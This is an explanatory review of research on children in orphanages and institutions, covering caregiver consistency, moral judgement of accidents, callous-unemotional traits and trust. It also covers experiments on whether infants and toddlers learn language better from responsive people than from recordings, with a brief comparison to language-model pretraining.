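In the early 2000s, the St. Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team tried to improve Russian orphanages from within. These orphanages, called Baby Homes, took children up to the age of four. The team first documented ordinary conditions there in *Characteristics of children, caregivers, and orphanages for young children in St. Petersburg*, because hardly anyone had described such places systematically. The children had adequate food, medical care and toys. But according to *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional and Relationship Experience*, the team's main report, carers went about their duties briskly and with little interaction, and a child had 9 to 12 carers a week and as many as 60 to 100 in the first two years.

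The team worked with three Baby Homes. The first carried on as before. In the second, carers learned to be warmer, to let children choose their own activities, and to respond to what each child did. The third had the same training and also reorganised its staffing. It halved the size of the groups and gave each group two main carers, who worked staggered shifts so that one of them was there for nearly all of the children's waking hours. Children no longer moved to a new ward as they grew older, and twice a day the carers had an uninterrupted hour to play with their own group.

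Staff left at about the same rate in all three homes. The new schedules reduced the number of carers each child met, but even in the reorganised home, a child who stayed for more than a year and a half met about thirty.

*Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) analysed 285 children without severe disabilities during roughly their first year in the homes. Examiners tested each child two or three times on a scale on which children in general average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The monthly changes below are for children who had come straight from hospital without living in a family.

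| | No intervention | Training only | Training and new staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children analysed | 95 | 104 | 86 |
| Children per group | 12 to 14 or more | 12 to 14 or more | About 6 |
| Carers per month | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 | About 6 |
| Social skills, points per month | −2.2 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Communication, points per month | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Cognition, points per month above the home with no intervention | – | +3.2 | +1.9 |

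A falling score means a child learned more slowly than others of the same age, not that the child lost skills. In the home with no intervention, social and communication scores fell by a standard deviation in about six or seven months. Training alone stopped this decline, though the small changes in the home that received only training could be due to chance. Training combined with new staffing clearly raised both social and communication scores. Both trained homes did better on cognition than the home with no intervention, and they did not differ reliably from each other.

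Hawk and colleagues concluded that responsive care matters more for cognitive development, even when the adults keep changing, and that having the same adults matters more for social development. The London results fit this well, since the children there had carers who talked a lot but kept changing, and they did better in intelligence than in relationships.

However, the reorganised home differed from the other trained home in more than the consistency of its carers. Its groups were half the size and mixed in age, and they had the protected hours for play. Observers also rated its carers as more responsive, even though carers in both homes had the same training, perhaps because it is easier to respond to six children than to a dozen. In the home with training alone, the ratings rose only modestly and did not exceed those in the untouched home until the second year. *Interventions to promote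 child development in institutionalized children*, a 2025 review, likewise reports that workshops without supervision often fail to improve carers' skills, while observation, feedback and coaching can help. Some of the social gain that Hawk and colleagues attribute to consistency may therefore have come from more responsive care.

There was also only one home for each treatment, and the team did not choose the homes at random. The analysis included 285 children, but if one home had a better director or kinder staff to begin with, every child there would have benefited, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the treatment. Including more homes per treatment, rather than more children from the same three homes, would have made this error less likely.

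At the start, about two months after arrival, children in the two trained homes also scored some 15 points lower in social skills than those in the untouched home. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test even if nothing has changed, so some of the improvement may not be real. But this effect could explain only why the children caught up. At the estimated rates, children in the reorganised home drew level with those in the untouched home within about three months and were roughly 15 points ahead after five or six. The two trained homes also began with similar social scores, so a low start cannot explain why one gained two points a month more than the other.

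Ninety of the 285 children had lived with relatives before coming to a Baby Home. In the home that was left unchanged, these children kept pace with others their age in social skills and communication, while those who had come straight from hospital fell behind. Even a few months in a family may have taught a baby how to get an adult's attention. But the children from families were generally older when they arrived, and nobody knows what their families were like.

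Despite these weaknesses, the study largely rules out better nutrition as an explanation for the gains, because food, medical care and sanitation stayed the same. The Romanian adoptee study could not rule this out. Something about the way adults looked after the children must have helped, unless the homes differed in some other way that the team missed. In *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families*, McCall, Muhamedrahimov and colleagues later asked the new parents of 135 of the children about attachment, behaviour and social development. The children had been with these families for almost three years on average. Follow-ups in Russia and the United States found that some benefits of the training and new staffing lasted.

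### Six children from Terezín

In October 1945 six German-Jewish orphans aged about three or four arrived at Bulldogs Bank, a house in Sussex. The Nazis had murdered their parents. The children had passed from one refuge to another before reaching Terezín (Theresienstadt) at between six months and one year old. They spent the next two to three years in its ward for motherless children, where other prisoners looked after them. The ward had no toys, and one of the carers, Martha Wenger, later wrote that the staff had no time to play.

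The psychoanalyst Anna Freud oversaw their care in Sussex, and Sophie Dann ran the house with her sister Gertrude. Freud and Sophie Dann published their observations in 1951. At first the children destroyed all the toys and treated the adults with indifference or open hostility. When angry, they hit, bit and spat, according to the '45 Aid Society's *Bulldogs Bank*.

The children behaved very differently with one another. If one child did not want to go for a walk, the others refused to go without her. They insisted that everyone get the same, even when a child was ill and needed different treatment. On outings they carried each other's coats and made sure everyone was safe. They also quarrelled loudly and were sometimes unfair to one of the girls, according to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *'An Experiment in Group Upbringing' by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann*.

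Within weeks the children were making the staff take turns and share as well. Early in 1946 they began to help the adults and to ask where absent staff were. By the spring they had started to take after the adults. They learned English, caught up with the nursery work expected at their age, and by the summer no longer seemed to recognise German. But the adults never became as important to them as the group. Freud and Dann described the children as hypersensitive, restless and aggressive, but "neither deficient, delinquent, nor psychotic".

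If the account is accurate, small children can learn to share and look after each other without a steady adult to teach them. These children had more than observation to learn from, because each had five companions who shouted back, comforted, demanded a turn and noticed an unfair share. They had years of contingent interaction with the same few people, which neither the London nurseries nor the ordinary Baby Homes offered with adults. At first, their concern did not extend to anyone outside the group. Having each other may have protected them, as it seems to have protected the Czech twins.

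The evidence is much weaker than in St Petersburg. Freud and Dann described only six children, all in their own care, and had no comparison group. The children had also had some adult care before they reached Sussex. Adults had kept them alive as babies, and they had been well looked after in a Czech castle and then at a reception camp in Windermere for several months. One of them, whom Freud and Dann called Ruth, had been closely attached to Wenger in the camp. She was the only one to form a daughterly bond with Gertrude Dann, and the one who became jealous and competitive with the other children. Freud and Dann thought that attachment to an adult can disturb a child's bonds with other children, but a single case can hardly establish that.

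Children in the London nurseries and the Baby Homes also had many other children around them, so company alone cannot explain the six children's devotion to one another. The six may have become so close because they stayed together, whereas ordinary Baby Homes moved children to new wards as they grew. Danger and repeated moves may also have drawn them together. Nobody recorded how they treated one another in the camp.

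## Moral judgement and concern for others after institutional care

The Terezín children looked after one another without a steady adult caregiver, but there were only six of them. Better evidence on how institutional rearing affects morality is scarce. The few existing studies suggest that people who have lived in institutions sometimes misread others' intentions and judge those who cause harm by accident more harshly. It is less clear whether they also have less concern for others.

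Most studies of institutional care did not measure moral judgement or concern for others. Moulson, Shutts and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of early institutionalization on the development of emotion processing*, listed what the Bucharest trial had examined by then. The list covered growth, IQ, language, executive functioning, brain activity, attachment and psychiatric symptoms, but not moral judgement, sharing or helping. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018) carried out the most direct study of moral judgement, in Colombia. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, they say it was the first to investigate both moral judgement and theory of mind in institutionalised adolescents.

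### Judging accidents and failed attempts

Baez and colleagues compared 35 boys and young men from a residential centre in Cali with 22 who lived with their biological families in the same district. The groups were similar in age (about sixteen on average), years of schooling and non-verbal reasoning.

Participants read 24 short stories and rated what the main character did, from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). Each story had four versions, combining an innocent or harmful intention with a harmless or harmful outcome. In an invented story of this kind, Marta serves soup to a guest who is allergic to nuts.

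| | The guest is fine | The guest falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Marta believes the soup is safe | No harm | Accidental harm |
| Marta believes the soup contains nuts and wants the guest to fall ill | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

When intention and outcome match, a reader can judge sensibly by looking at either. The accident is harder to judge because, to excuse Marta, the reader has to remember that she thought the soup was safe when it was not. Hers is a false belief like those in the tests that deaf homesigners failed.

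The institutionalised group judged accidental harm about one standard deviation less permissible than the other group did. The groups did not differ detectably on the other three versions. The institutionalised participants also judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to hurt someone, while the other group judged the failed attempts more harshly. Four-year-olds often give more weight to the outcome than to the intention, and children usually become more willing to excuse accidents between the ages of five and eleven.

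In a second task, participants watched eleven picture sequences in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt another by accident, or did no harm. After each, they said whether the action was deliberate, how sad they felt for the victim, how upset they were, how bad the intention was, and how much punishment the action deserved. The institutionalised group recognised accidents less reliably and wanted more punishment for them. In the reported tests, the groups did not differ in how sad they felt for the victim or how upset they were.

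### Possible reasons for the harsher judgements

Baez and colleagues think that difficulty with theory of mind explains at least part of the pattern. They showed people 17 photographs of eyes and asked them to choose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling. The institutionalised group got 7.8 right on average and the others 10.1, while guessing would give about four. People with lower scores judged accidents more harshly and wanted more punishment for them. But belonging to the institutionalised group still predicted harsher judgement after the researchers accounted for these scores and for executive functioning, so the scores do not explain the whole difference.

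The institutionalised group also had weaker executive functioning, particularly in working memory and in holding back a first response. Baez and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a statistical adjustment that estimates how the groups would differ if their executive functioning were equal.

| Measure | Institutionalised group | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement of accidents | Harsher | Still harsher, but by less |
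| Punishment for accidents | More | Still more |
| Recognising accidents | Less accurate | No reliable difference |
| Eyes test | Lower scores | Still lower |

Some participants may therefore have called an accident deliberate because they answered hastily or lost track of the pictures. But if life in the institution weakened executive functioning, and this made judgements harsher, adjusting for executive functioning hides part of the institution's effect.

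A general inability to keep track of beliefs would not explain the results well, because attempted harm also involves a false belief. A reader who ignored Marta's mistaken belief that the soup contains nuts would see only a host serving harmless soup. Yet the institutionalised group was not detectably more lenient about failed attempts. Baez and colleagues suggest that excusing an accident is especially hard because the reader must set aside a strong reaction to the injury. A failed attempt injures nobody, so there is no such reaction to set aside.

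Alternatively, some of the boys may have learned to suspect people who hurt others. The boys had entered the institution because of extreme poverty, neglect or abuse. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* (Benarous, Guilé and colleagues, 2015) found seven studies of whether maltreated children tend to see hostile intent in ambiguous situations, and three reported that they do. A boy who has often heard an abusive adult call an injury an accident has reason to doubt the next person who says so. To separate the effects of abuse from those of institutional life, researchers would also need to test adolescents who had suffered abuse but stayed with their families.

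The Cali study is also weak evidence about early deprivation. Its participants had entered the institution at ten and a half on average, after most of the years in which children learn to excuse accidents. Baez and colleagues tested them only once, so they cannot rule out that the boys already judged accidents harshly before they arrived. Critics also argue that the eyes test measures how well people recognise emotions. A false-belief task would have been closer to what the accident stories require.

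The sample was also small. With 35 people in one group and 22 in the other, the study would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The groups could therefore have differed moderately in their judgement of attempted harm or their sadness for victims. The reported test on sadness measured only whether the gap between the groups changed with the kind of scene, so it could have missed one group feeling slightly less sadness for everyone.

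### Understanding other people after early deprivation

The Romanian adoptees in Britain are more informative about early deprivation because they spent their first months or years in institutions. Emma Colvert and her colleagues tested the adoptees' theory of mind at age eleven with the Strange Stories, in which characters joke, lie, misunderstand one another or say things they don't mean. *What Do You Have in Mind*, a review of such tests, describes a story in which a girl is ungrateful when her mother brings her favourite meal. The mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" The child taking the test has to say whether this is true and why the mother said it.

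Kerr-Davis, Westlake and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Maltreatment and Mentalization*, report theory-of-mind scores for 118 Romanian adoptees and 47 children adopted within Britain. The Romanian adoptees did worse, and scores fell moderately with time spent in deprivation (r = −.37), which accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation. The association may not be specific to theory of mind, because low IQ was also more common among the children with long stays, and explaining sarcasm takes good language as well as an understanding of what the speaker thinks.

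Benarous and colleagues reviewed twelve studies of maltreated children. Both studies of false belief found that maltreated children did worse, even after adjustment for IQ. But on tasks that required children to take another person's point of view, two studies found differences that disappeared after the researchers adjusted for IQ and, in one of them, for other factors too. Only one of the twelve studies took psychiatric problems into account.

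Moulson and colleagues tested simpler social understanding in the Bucharest children at ages eight to ten. The children first sorted photographs of happy, sad, fearful and angry faces, with expressions ranging from faint to intense. Those originally assigned to care as usual needed a stronger smile to recognise happiness than the foster group did, but were as sensitive to the other emotions. The children then chose whom they would rather play with from pairs of happier and angrier faces, and whom they would want to help from pairs of happier and sadder faces.

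The care-as-usual group was less accurate at choosing a playmate, but equally good at choosing whom to help. All the groups did well overall. Pointing at a sad face requires no sacrifice, so the answers show that the children knew who needed help, but not whether they would have helped. Moulson and colleagues excluded children with an IQ below 70 because they might not have understood the instructions. This removed 13 of the 41 care-as-usual children and 11 of the 48 foster children, so the results may understate the harm, and the remaining groups were no longer strictly those formed by random assignment.

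### Callous-unemotional traits

A person can understand someone's distress and be indifferent to it. Psychologists measure this indifference as part of callous-unemotional traits. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, believed that early separation and a lack of parental care could make young people "affectionless". Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) write in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* that some children who score high on these traits may have learned to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect, while others seem to have been less emotionally responsive from the start.

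Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, compared 95 children from the Bucharest trial, who were nearly thirteen, with 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions had higher levels of callous-unemotional traits on average. Boys in the foster care group had lower levels than boys in the care-as-usual group, but there was no such clear benefit for girls.

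Humphreys and colleagues also looked at how carers behaved when the boys were three and a half. How well the carers responded to a child's distress partly explained the benefit of foster care, while their general warmth did not. One interpretation is that boys learn to take other people's distress seriously when someone takes theirs seriously. But, as with the analysis of IQ, the children may have influenced the care they received.

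The effect of foster care is less certain than this explanation suggests. Pasalich and colleagues point out that the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly when boys and girls were analysed together. Children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. But usually only a few per cent of people score that high, so the ratio probably depends on a handful of children. A benefit that appears in only one sex also needs replication, because a chance result is more likely when researchers analyse several subgroups.

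In *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) examined whether callous adoptees in the British study also had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent and serious misbehaviour, at fifteen. Parents and teenagers each completed a 24-item questionnaire, and the researchers counted the top fifth of scores as high. By the parents' account, 19 of the 22 high scorers with complete data (86 per cent) did not have conduct disorder. Kumsta and colleagues took this as evidence that callousness and misconduct can occur separately, and suggested that stable adoptive families may have kept the traits from leading to bad behaviour.

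The figure is less striking than it looks, because 94 per cent of all the teenagers in the sample did not have conduct disorder. The diagnosis was about three times as common among the high scorers (3 of 22) as among the rest (4 of 98). With only seven cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a link. In Bucharest, higher callous-unemotional scores were associated with more symptoms of conduct disorder.

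Kumsta and colleagues concluded that institutional deprivation can produce callous-unemotional traits. Their data support this only weakly, since high and low scorers did not differ reliably in how long they had spent in institutions. One of the questionnaire's three parts measures being unemotional, so a teenager who hides his feelings can score higher without caring less about others. Parents also gave the teenagers higher scores than the teenagers gave themselves, and the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (.57).

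### Trust, sharing and everyday kindness

Games with real choices avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. In *To trust or not to trust*, Pitula and colleagues (2017) compared 53 young people adopted from institutions abroad, at about one year old on average, with 33 raised by their birth families. They were about thirteen when they played a game in which they decided each round whether to share coins with a different anonymous peer, who might return a larger number or nothing. The peers were more trustworthy in some stretches than in others. The players also made the same choices with a computerised lottery that carried the same risk.

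The adopted players shared less with their peers than they put into the lottery, especially if they had been adopted after their first birthday. This points to mistrust rather than a dislike of gambling, which would have made them hold back equally from both. The comparison group shared more with peers than it put into the lottery. It also kept sharing when peers returned nothing, while the adopted players quickly adjusted to how their peers behaved.

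Pitula and colleagues describe the adopted players as more mistrusting but potentially more accurate. They see the results as evidence of a sensitive period for trust, but this study, like the Romanian ones, cannot separate age at adoption from length of deprivation. Withholding coins from strangers who may keep them also doesn't show selfishness, because players could share in the hope of profit.

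Caution may still be a disadvantage outside the game. *Trust in adolescence*, a review of such experiments, describes a study in which teenagers who trusted more had better relationships with their peers three years later. The association was stronger for teenagers who had had bad family experiences.

In a dictator game, the player divides something with a person who cannot give anything back, so it measures generosity more directly than a trust game does. Two studies of children outside institutions show that researchers using the dictator game would have to take poverty into account. Chen, Zhu and Chen (2013), in *Family Income Affects Children's Altruistic Behavior in the Dictator Game*, gave stickers to 469 four-year-olds in rural China. Children from poorer families gave more away, and those whose parents had left to work elsewhere were as generous as the rest. But Safra, Tecu and colleagues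 (2016), in *Neighborhood Deprivation Negatively Impacts Children's Prosocial Behavior*, tested 39 children aged six and seven in a Romanian city and found that those from the harsher neighbourhood shared less with a stranger. A difference in generosity between institutionalised and other children could therefore reflect what they were used to owning.

Ordinary children also fall short of their own standards. *I Should but I Won't* describes experiments in which young children said that others should share stickers fairly but kept more for themselves. The same behaviour in a child from an institution would not, by itself, be evidence of an effect of institutional care.

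The few studies that record everyday behaviour in institutions describe many acts of kindness. Kaneko and Hamazaki's *Prosocial Behavior Manifestations of Young Children in an Orphanage* analysed 562 episodes of helping, comforting and giving involving 129 small children in Japan. Of these episodes, 470 involved other children. The youngest child to show such behaviour was a nine-month-old girl who comforted a crying baby. In Brazil, Costa, Cavalcante and Fonseca filmed five institutionalised children aged four to six in a school yard for 250 minutes each and counted 26 acts of care, about one every 48 minutes.

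Neither study included children raised at home, so we can't tell whether these numbers are high or low. The Japanese episodes also came from anecdotal notes, and observers are more likely to write down a kind act than the times a child walked past someone crying. Still, the records show that small children in institutions can act kindly. These children had a lot of contingent interaction with one another, as the Terezín children did.

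### Misjudging an accident while caring about the victim

Someone who condemns an accident may care a great deal about the person who was hurt. The young men in Cali reported about as much sadness for victims as the comparison group did. If they had been indifferent to victims, they might also have been lenient about accidents. Baez and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Young and colleagues in which people with psychopathic traits judged accidents more permissible than other people did.

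If the Cali result holds up, these participants' difficulty was mainly with moral knowledge. They wanted to punish people whom most others would excuse, but they still had the concern that usually motivates people to protect victims. In psychopathic people, the difficulty seems to be mostly with motivation.

The boys in the Bucharest care-as-usual group may also have had reduced concern for others, so institutional care may not always leave concern intact. They had entered institutions as babies, whereas most of the participants in Cali had first spent about ten years in families. Concern for others could therefore depend more on early care, while later institutional care could still impair the understanding of accidents. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different measures in different countries. To test it, researchers could give accident stories to people who entered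 institutions at different ages, and then offer them a chance to help a victim by giving up something of their own.

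## Children who heard speech but had no one to talk with

Children in institutions had staff or other children who answered them at least some of the time. Children who learn from recorded speech get no answers, which makes them the closest human counterpart to a language model in pretraining. In one study, American babies learned to tell two Mandarin sounds apart after playing with Mandarin speakers, but not after watching films of the same people. In another, toddlers learned new verbs over video chat but not from a prerecorded video. Older children depend less on responses and can learn words from television and from other people's conversations.

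### Mandarin from people and from DVDs

Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds in any language. Between six and twelve months they become much worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse this decline. They randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to hear either Mandarin or English in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Four native speakers took turns reading to the babies and playing with toys. They used the babies' names and often made eye contact.

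The test used two Mandarin consonants that do not occur in English. Americans often hear both as "chee" or "she", according to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked. One sound played repeatedly, then sometimes changed to the other. If a baby turned towards the loudspeaker when the sound changed, a mechanical toy appeared as a reward. The sound did not change on about half of the thirty trials, so a baby who turned at random would score about 50 per cent. The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7 per cent on average, and those who had heard English scored 56.7. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

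In a second experiment, another 32 babies received the Mandarin sessions on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. The films showed the same four speakers with the same books and toys, and the speakers appeared to look at the baby. Neither group did reliably better than the babies who had heard only English. Less speech cannot explain this result, because the DVDs contained about 50,000 syllables, 50% more than the live sessions.

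However, a live speaker differs from a film in several ways at once. She is present, responds to the baby, and holds the baby's attention better. On a scale of one to five, observers rated the babies' attention at an average of 3.53 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for the film and 1.48 for the sound alone. The film held attention better than the sound alone but taught the babies no more, which is slight evidence that attention does not fully explain the live speaker's advantage. But it may be that neither the film nor the sound alone held the babies' attention well enough for them to learn.

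Kuhl and colleagues also did not randomly assign babies to live or recorded speech, because they ran the two as separate experiments. Only 10 of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group completed the study, compared with 28 of the 32 who had the recordings. If the babies who dropped out were more restless, those who remained may have been unusually good learners.

Babies can learn some things from recordings. Kuhl (2007), in *Is speech learning ‘gated’ by the social brain?*, describes an experiment in which babies of six and eight months listened for two minutes to sounds from a continuous range between two syllables. Those who heard mostly sounds near the two ends could then tell the end sounds apart, but those who heard mostly sounds from the middle could not. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes studies in which babies regained sensitivity to faces of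 another race after three weeks of daily videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their routines. Kuhl thinks a simple recording can be enough for babies to learn a simple pattern, but that they need a person to find the pattern in thousands of syllables of natural speech.

### Presence, response and company

Sarah Roseberry and colleagues (2014) used video chat to separate the effects of a speaker's responses from those of her physical presence, since she could respond without being in the room. They randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn verbs from a person in the room, a person on video chat or a recording, according to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013).

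*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how the experimenter taught four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. In the live and video-chat groups, she first called the children by name and played with them. The recording showed her teaching a different child over video chat, so her pauses and reactions did not match what the watching child did. In the test, characters from a children's programme did the named action on one side of the screen and something else on the other, while a voice asked, "Where is meeping?"

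Children learned the verbs from the person in the room and over video chat, but not from the recording. They also recognised the actions when different people performed them. The experimenter was on a screen in both the video chat and the recording, so her responses seem to have mattered more than her physical presence. But each group had only about a dozen children. The recording may also have taught them less than ordinary television would, because watching someone react to an unseen child may be more confusing than watching a programme made for an audience.

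A larger experiment did not find the same benefit from video chat. Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, taught 176 toddlers the invented word "modi". The speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a transparent bin, then looked into the bucket and said, "I see a modi!" To learn the word, the children had to work out from her gaze that she meant the object they could not see. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen. She either used the child's name and paused when the child became distracted, or followed a script whatever the child did. The children then had to pick out the modi four times, so guessing would score two on average. An asterisk marks scores reliably better than guessing.

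| Speaker | Score at 24 months | Score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On a screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On a screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The older children learned more from a speaker in the room than from one on a screen, and whether she responded to them made no reliable difference. Among the younger children, only those with a responsive speaker in the room did better than guessing. However, the scores of the four younger groups did not differ reliably from one another, so the result does not establish that younger children needed the speaker to be both present and responsive.

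Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Roseberry's team taught and tested the verbs on a screen, while the children in the modi study had to apply what they saw on a screen to real objects. Roseberry's team also repeated each verb twelve times and let the children play with the experimenter over video chat first. The children in the modi study had no such introduction, and video chat was not yet common. Troseth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two-year-olds used directions from a woman on live video to find a hidden toy, after she had chatted and played "Simon Says" with them for five minutes. Toddlers may have to discover that a person on a screen can see and hear them before her responses help them learn.

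An experiment on babbling isolates the effect of a response's timing more cleanly. Kuhl describes how half of the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched their babies as soon as the babies made a sound. The experimenter told the other mothers to do the same whenever a baby in the first group had made a sound, so both groups of babies received similar amounts of affection. The babies whose mothers responded to their own sounds babbled more, and their babbling was closer to adult speech. However, they may have been using their most advanced existing sounds more often instead of learning new ones.

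The response can come from a device instead of a person. Heather Kirkorian and colleagues showed 116 children aged two to three a touchscreen video of an actress naming an object. Some only watched, some had to touch anywhere on the screen, and some had to touch the place where the object was. The youngest children learned the word only if they had to touch the right place, probably because this directed their attention to the object at the right moment. Slightly older children could learn by watching, and having to touch a particular place seemed to hinder them.

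Kuhl mentions a similar result in songbirds. Young zebra finches normally need to see an adult bird to learn its song, but they can learn from recordings if they press a key to play them.

A third experiment gave some babies a companion who did not know the language. Sarah Roseberry Lytle, who had led the video-chat study, and her colleagues randomly assigned 31 nine-month-olds to watch short videos of a Mandarin speaker either alone or beside another baby. Babies in both groups could start the videos by touching a screen, but the videos did not respond to them while playing. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that babies with a partner showed more mature brain responses to the speech sounds, especially if they met new partners more often. Differences in how much the babies watched or how often they touched the screen did not explain the benefit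 of having a partner.

The other baby could not teach Mandarin, so the benefit must have come from something other than information about the language. Kuhl, who worked on the study, thinks that company raises babies' arousal and so helps them learn. But babies also respond to each other, so the partner provided some contingent interaction too. Company may also have contributed to the 2003 result, because the babies in the live sessions sat in groups of one to three.

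### Jim

These experiments lasted at most a few weeks, but Jim, a hearing boy with deaf parents, spent years hearing English mainly from television, and briefly at a nursery school. Sachs, Bard and Johnson (1981) report in *Language learning with restricted input* that his mother cared for him and his younger brother almost all the time and neither spoke nor signed to them. At three years and nine months, Jim could talk, but his speech was below the level expected for his age and he put sentences together in odd ways.

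Jim then received help with his speech, and the odd patterns had disappeared by age four years and two months. In later years his everyday speech and schoolwork were normal, though he had some weak areas on language tests. His brother was twenty months old at the start and did not speak. He then learned language normally, with Jim as a model.

Later researchers have made Jim's case sound more conclusive than it is. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites it as evidence that children cannot acquire a language from television, and describes deaf parents who tried "in vain" to teach their children English that way. But Jim was already talking before anyone intervened, so he had learned some English from television, nursery school or both, though nobody can say how much came from each.

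His case cannot isolate the effect of lacking English conversation either, because his mother did not sign to him. Like homesigners, he grew up without a full language that he shared with the person who looked after him. A hearing child who heard English only on television but whose parents signed fluently would be a better test, because that child would already have a first language and plenty of conversation.

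Jim's recovery is evidence against a critical period that closes before the age of four. He recovered far more fully than Genie, though she was much older and had suffered far worse treatment. Children of Jim's age improve quickly anyway, and there was no similar child who went without help to compare him with. Still, the help probably mattered, because his odd speech patterns had persisted through years of watching television and disappeared within five months of intervention.

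### Learning from other people's conversations

Unlike a child's family, people on television don't respond to the child, and they usually talk about things that are not in the room. A child who overhears relatives talking to each other at home also gets no response, but can often see what they are talking about.

The Mayan children in southern Mexico learn to talk at about the usual ages even though adults seldom speak to them directly, so they may learn much of their language by overhearing others. But their families presumably respond to them in other ways, such as picking them up when they cry, so they do not learn entirely by observation.

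Experiments have tested overhearing more directly. Troseth and colleagues cite studies by Nameera Akhtar and others in which toddlers readily learned words from people talking to each other. Toddlers have even learned this way from conversations on video. Someone who addresses another person still looks at the object and reacts to the listener, so an observer can often work out what a new word refers to. Troseth and colleagues suggest this may be why their older toddlers learned from an unresponsive speaker in the room. Children who attend nurseries often hear speech meant for somebody else.

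Overheard speech may still be less useful than conversation. *A year in words* analysed day-long recordings from a preschool class for children who needed early support. Children whose teachers took turns talking with them vocalised more and gained more vocabulary over the year, as did children who heard more speech from their classmates. Children who heard more adult speech outside these exchanges spoke less and made slower progress. This need not mean that the speech did harm, since a teacher may talk more at a child who seldom answers, and a child has fewer chances to speak while an adult is talking.

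### How the disadvantage of video changes with age

Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to the age of six. On average, children who learned from video scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who learned face to face. Education Week (2020) explains that if the average child taught by video were at the 50th percentile, the average child taught in person would be at the 69th. The gap was about half as large in children over three, which would put the child taught in person at about the 60th percentile. The true differences may be smaller, because Strouse and Samson found signs that studies with large differences were more likely to be published.

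Live video did no better than prerecorded video in this analysis. If the main problem with recordings were that they do not respond to the child, live video would be expected to do better. But the analysis compared different studies, which also varied in what they taught, and a speaker on live video does not always respond to the child.

The gap was largest in studies where children watched on a screen as somebody hid a toy, then had to find it in a real room. Young children may therefore struggle partly because they do not realise that what they see on a screen applies to the real world. In another experiment with the "modi" procedure, more children learned the word when their parents told them that the objects on television were the same as those in the room.

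Other studies also suggest that children gradually need less help from the speaker. Adults usually talk to babies in a higher, slower and more exaggerated voice. In an experiment in *Look Who's Talking NOW!*, 21-month-olds as a group learned new words only from speech in this style, but those with larger vocabularies could also learn from ordinary speech. By 27 months, children as a group could learn from ordinary speech.

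Older children learn from recordings. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* reviews studies of children aged 3 to 11, many of whom knew more of the tested words after watching videos that contained them. A meta-analysis of 63 studies of younger children, summarised by the education website EdCentral, also found that they learned words from screens. The average effect was 0.30 in experiments, but studies that measured children's ordinary screen use found almost no association with vocabulary (0.07). Children can evidently learn words that researchers choose and test, but watching more at home does not seem to noticeably increase their vocabulary. Watching may replace conversation, or the programmes may contain few words the children don't already know.

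These older children's success does not prove that observation alone can teach a first language. By three, most children have had years of conversation and already know many words and what people usually mean by looking or pointing. They can use that knowledge to understand a recording. Jim had much less of this knowledge and may have learned less from the same kind of programme as a result.

### What a partner adds

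Kuhl offers two explanations for why babies learn better from people than from recordings. A partner may increase a baby's attention and motivation, or may supply information that a recording lacks. Babies in her live sessions watched the door expectantly and became excited when the speaker arrived, while babies in the recorded sessions did not. But the live speaker also looked at the toys and pictures as she talked about them, and the babies could follow her gaze.

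A partner can make the same words much easier to learn by choosing when to say them. Suppose a girl hears the word "dog" ten times while a dog, a ball and a cup are in view. If her father waits until she seems to be looking at the dog, he may be right eight times. If a recording plays the word regardless of where she is looking, she will be looking at the dog about three times, assuming she looks at the three things equally often. Elika Bergelson found that babies understood more words if they more often heard the names of things they were looking at, although parents may also name more things for babies who already understand more.

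Attention and information probably both matter, to different degrees for different tasks. For speech sounds, the result with pairs of babies favours attention and motivation, because the companion knew no Mandarin. Bosseler (2024), working with Kuhl, proposes that an adult's smiles, eye contact and timely responses draw a baby's attention to speech. Attention alone is a poor explanation for how toddlers learn words, because the children who watched most closely in the modi study were no more likely to learn the word. According to the reported averages, the younger children watched the screen about 96 per cent of the time and the speaker in the room only 82 to 88 per cent, although the difference is reversed in the article's text. Watching closely was not enough for them to work out which object the speaker meant or to apply the word to a real one.

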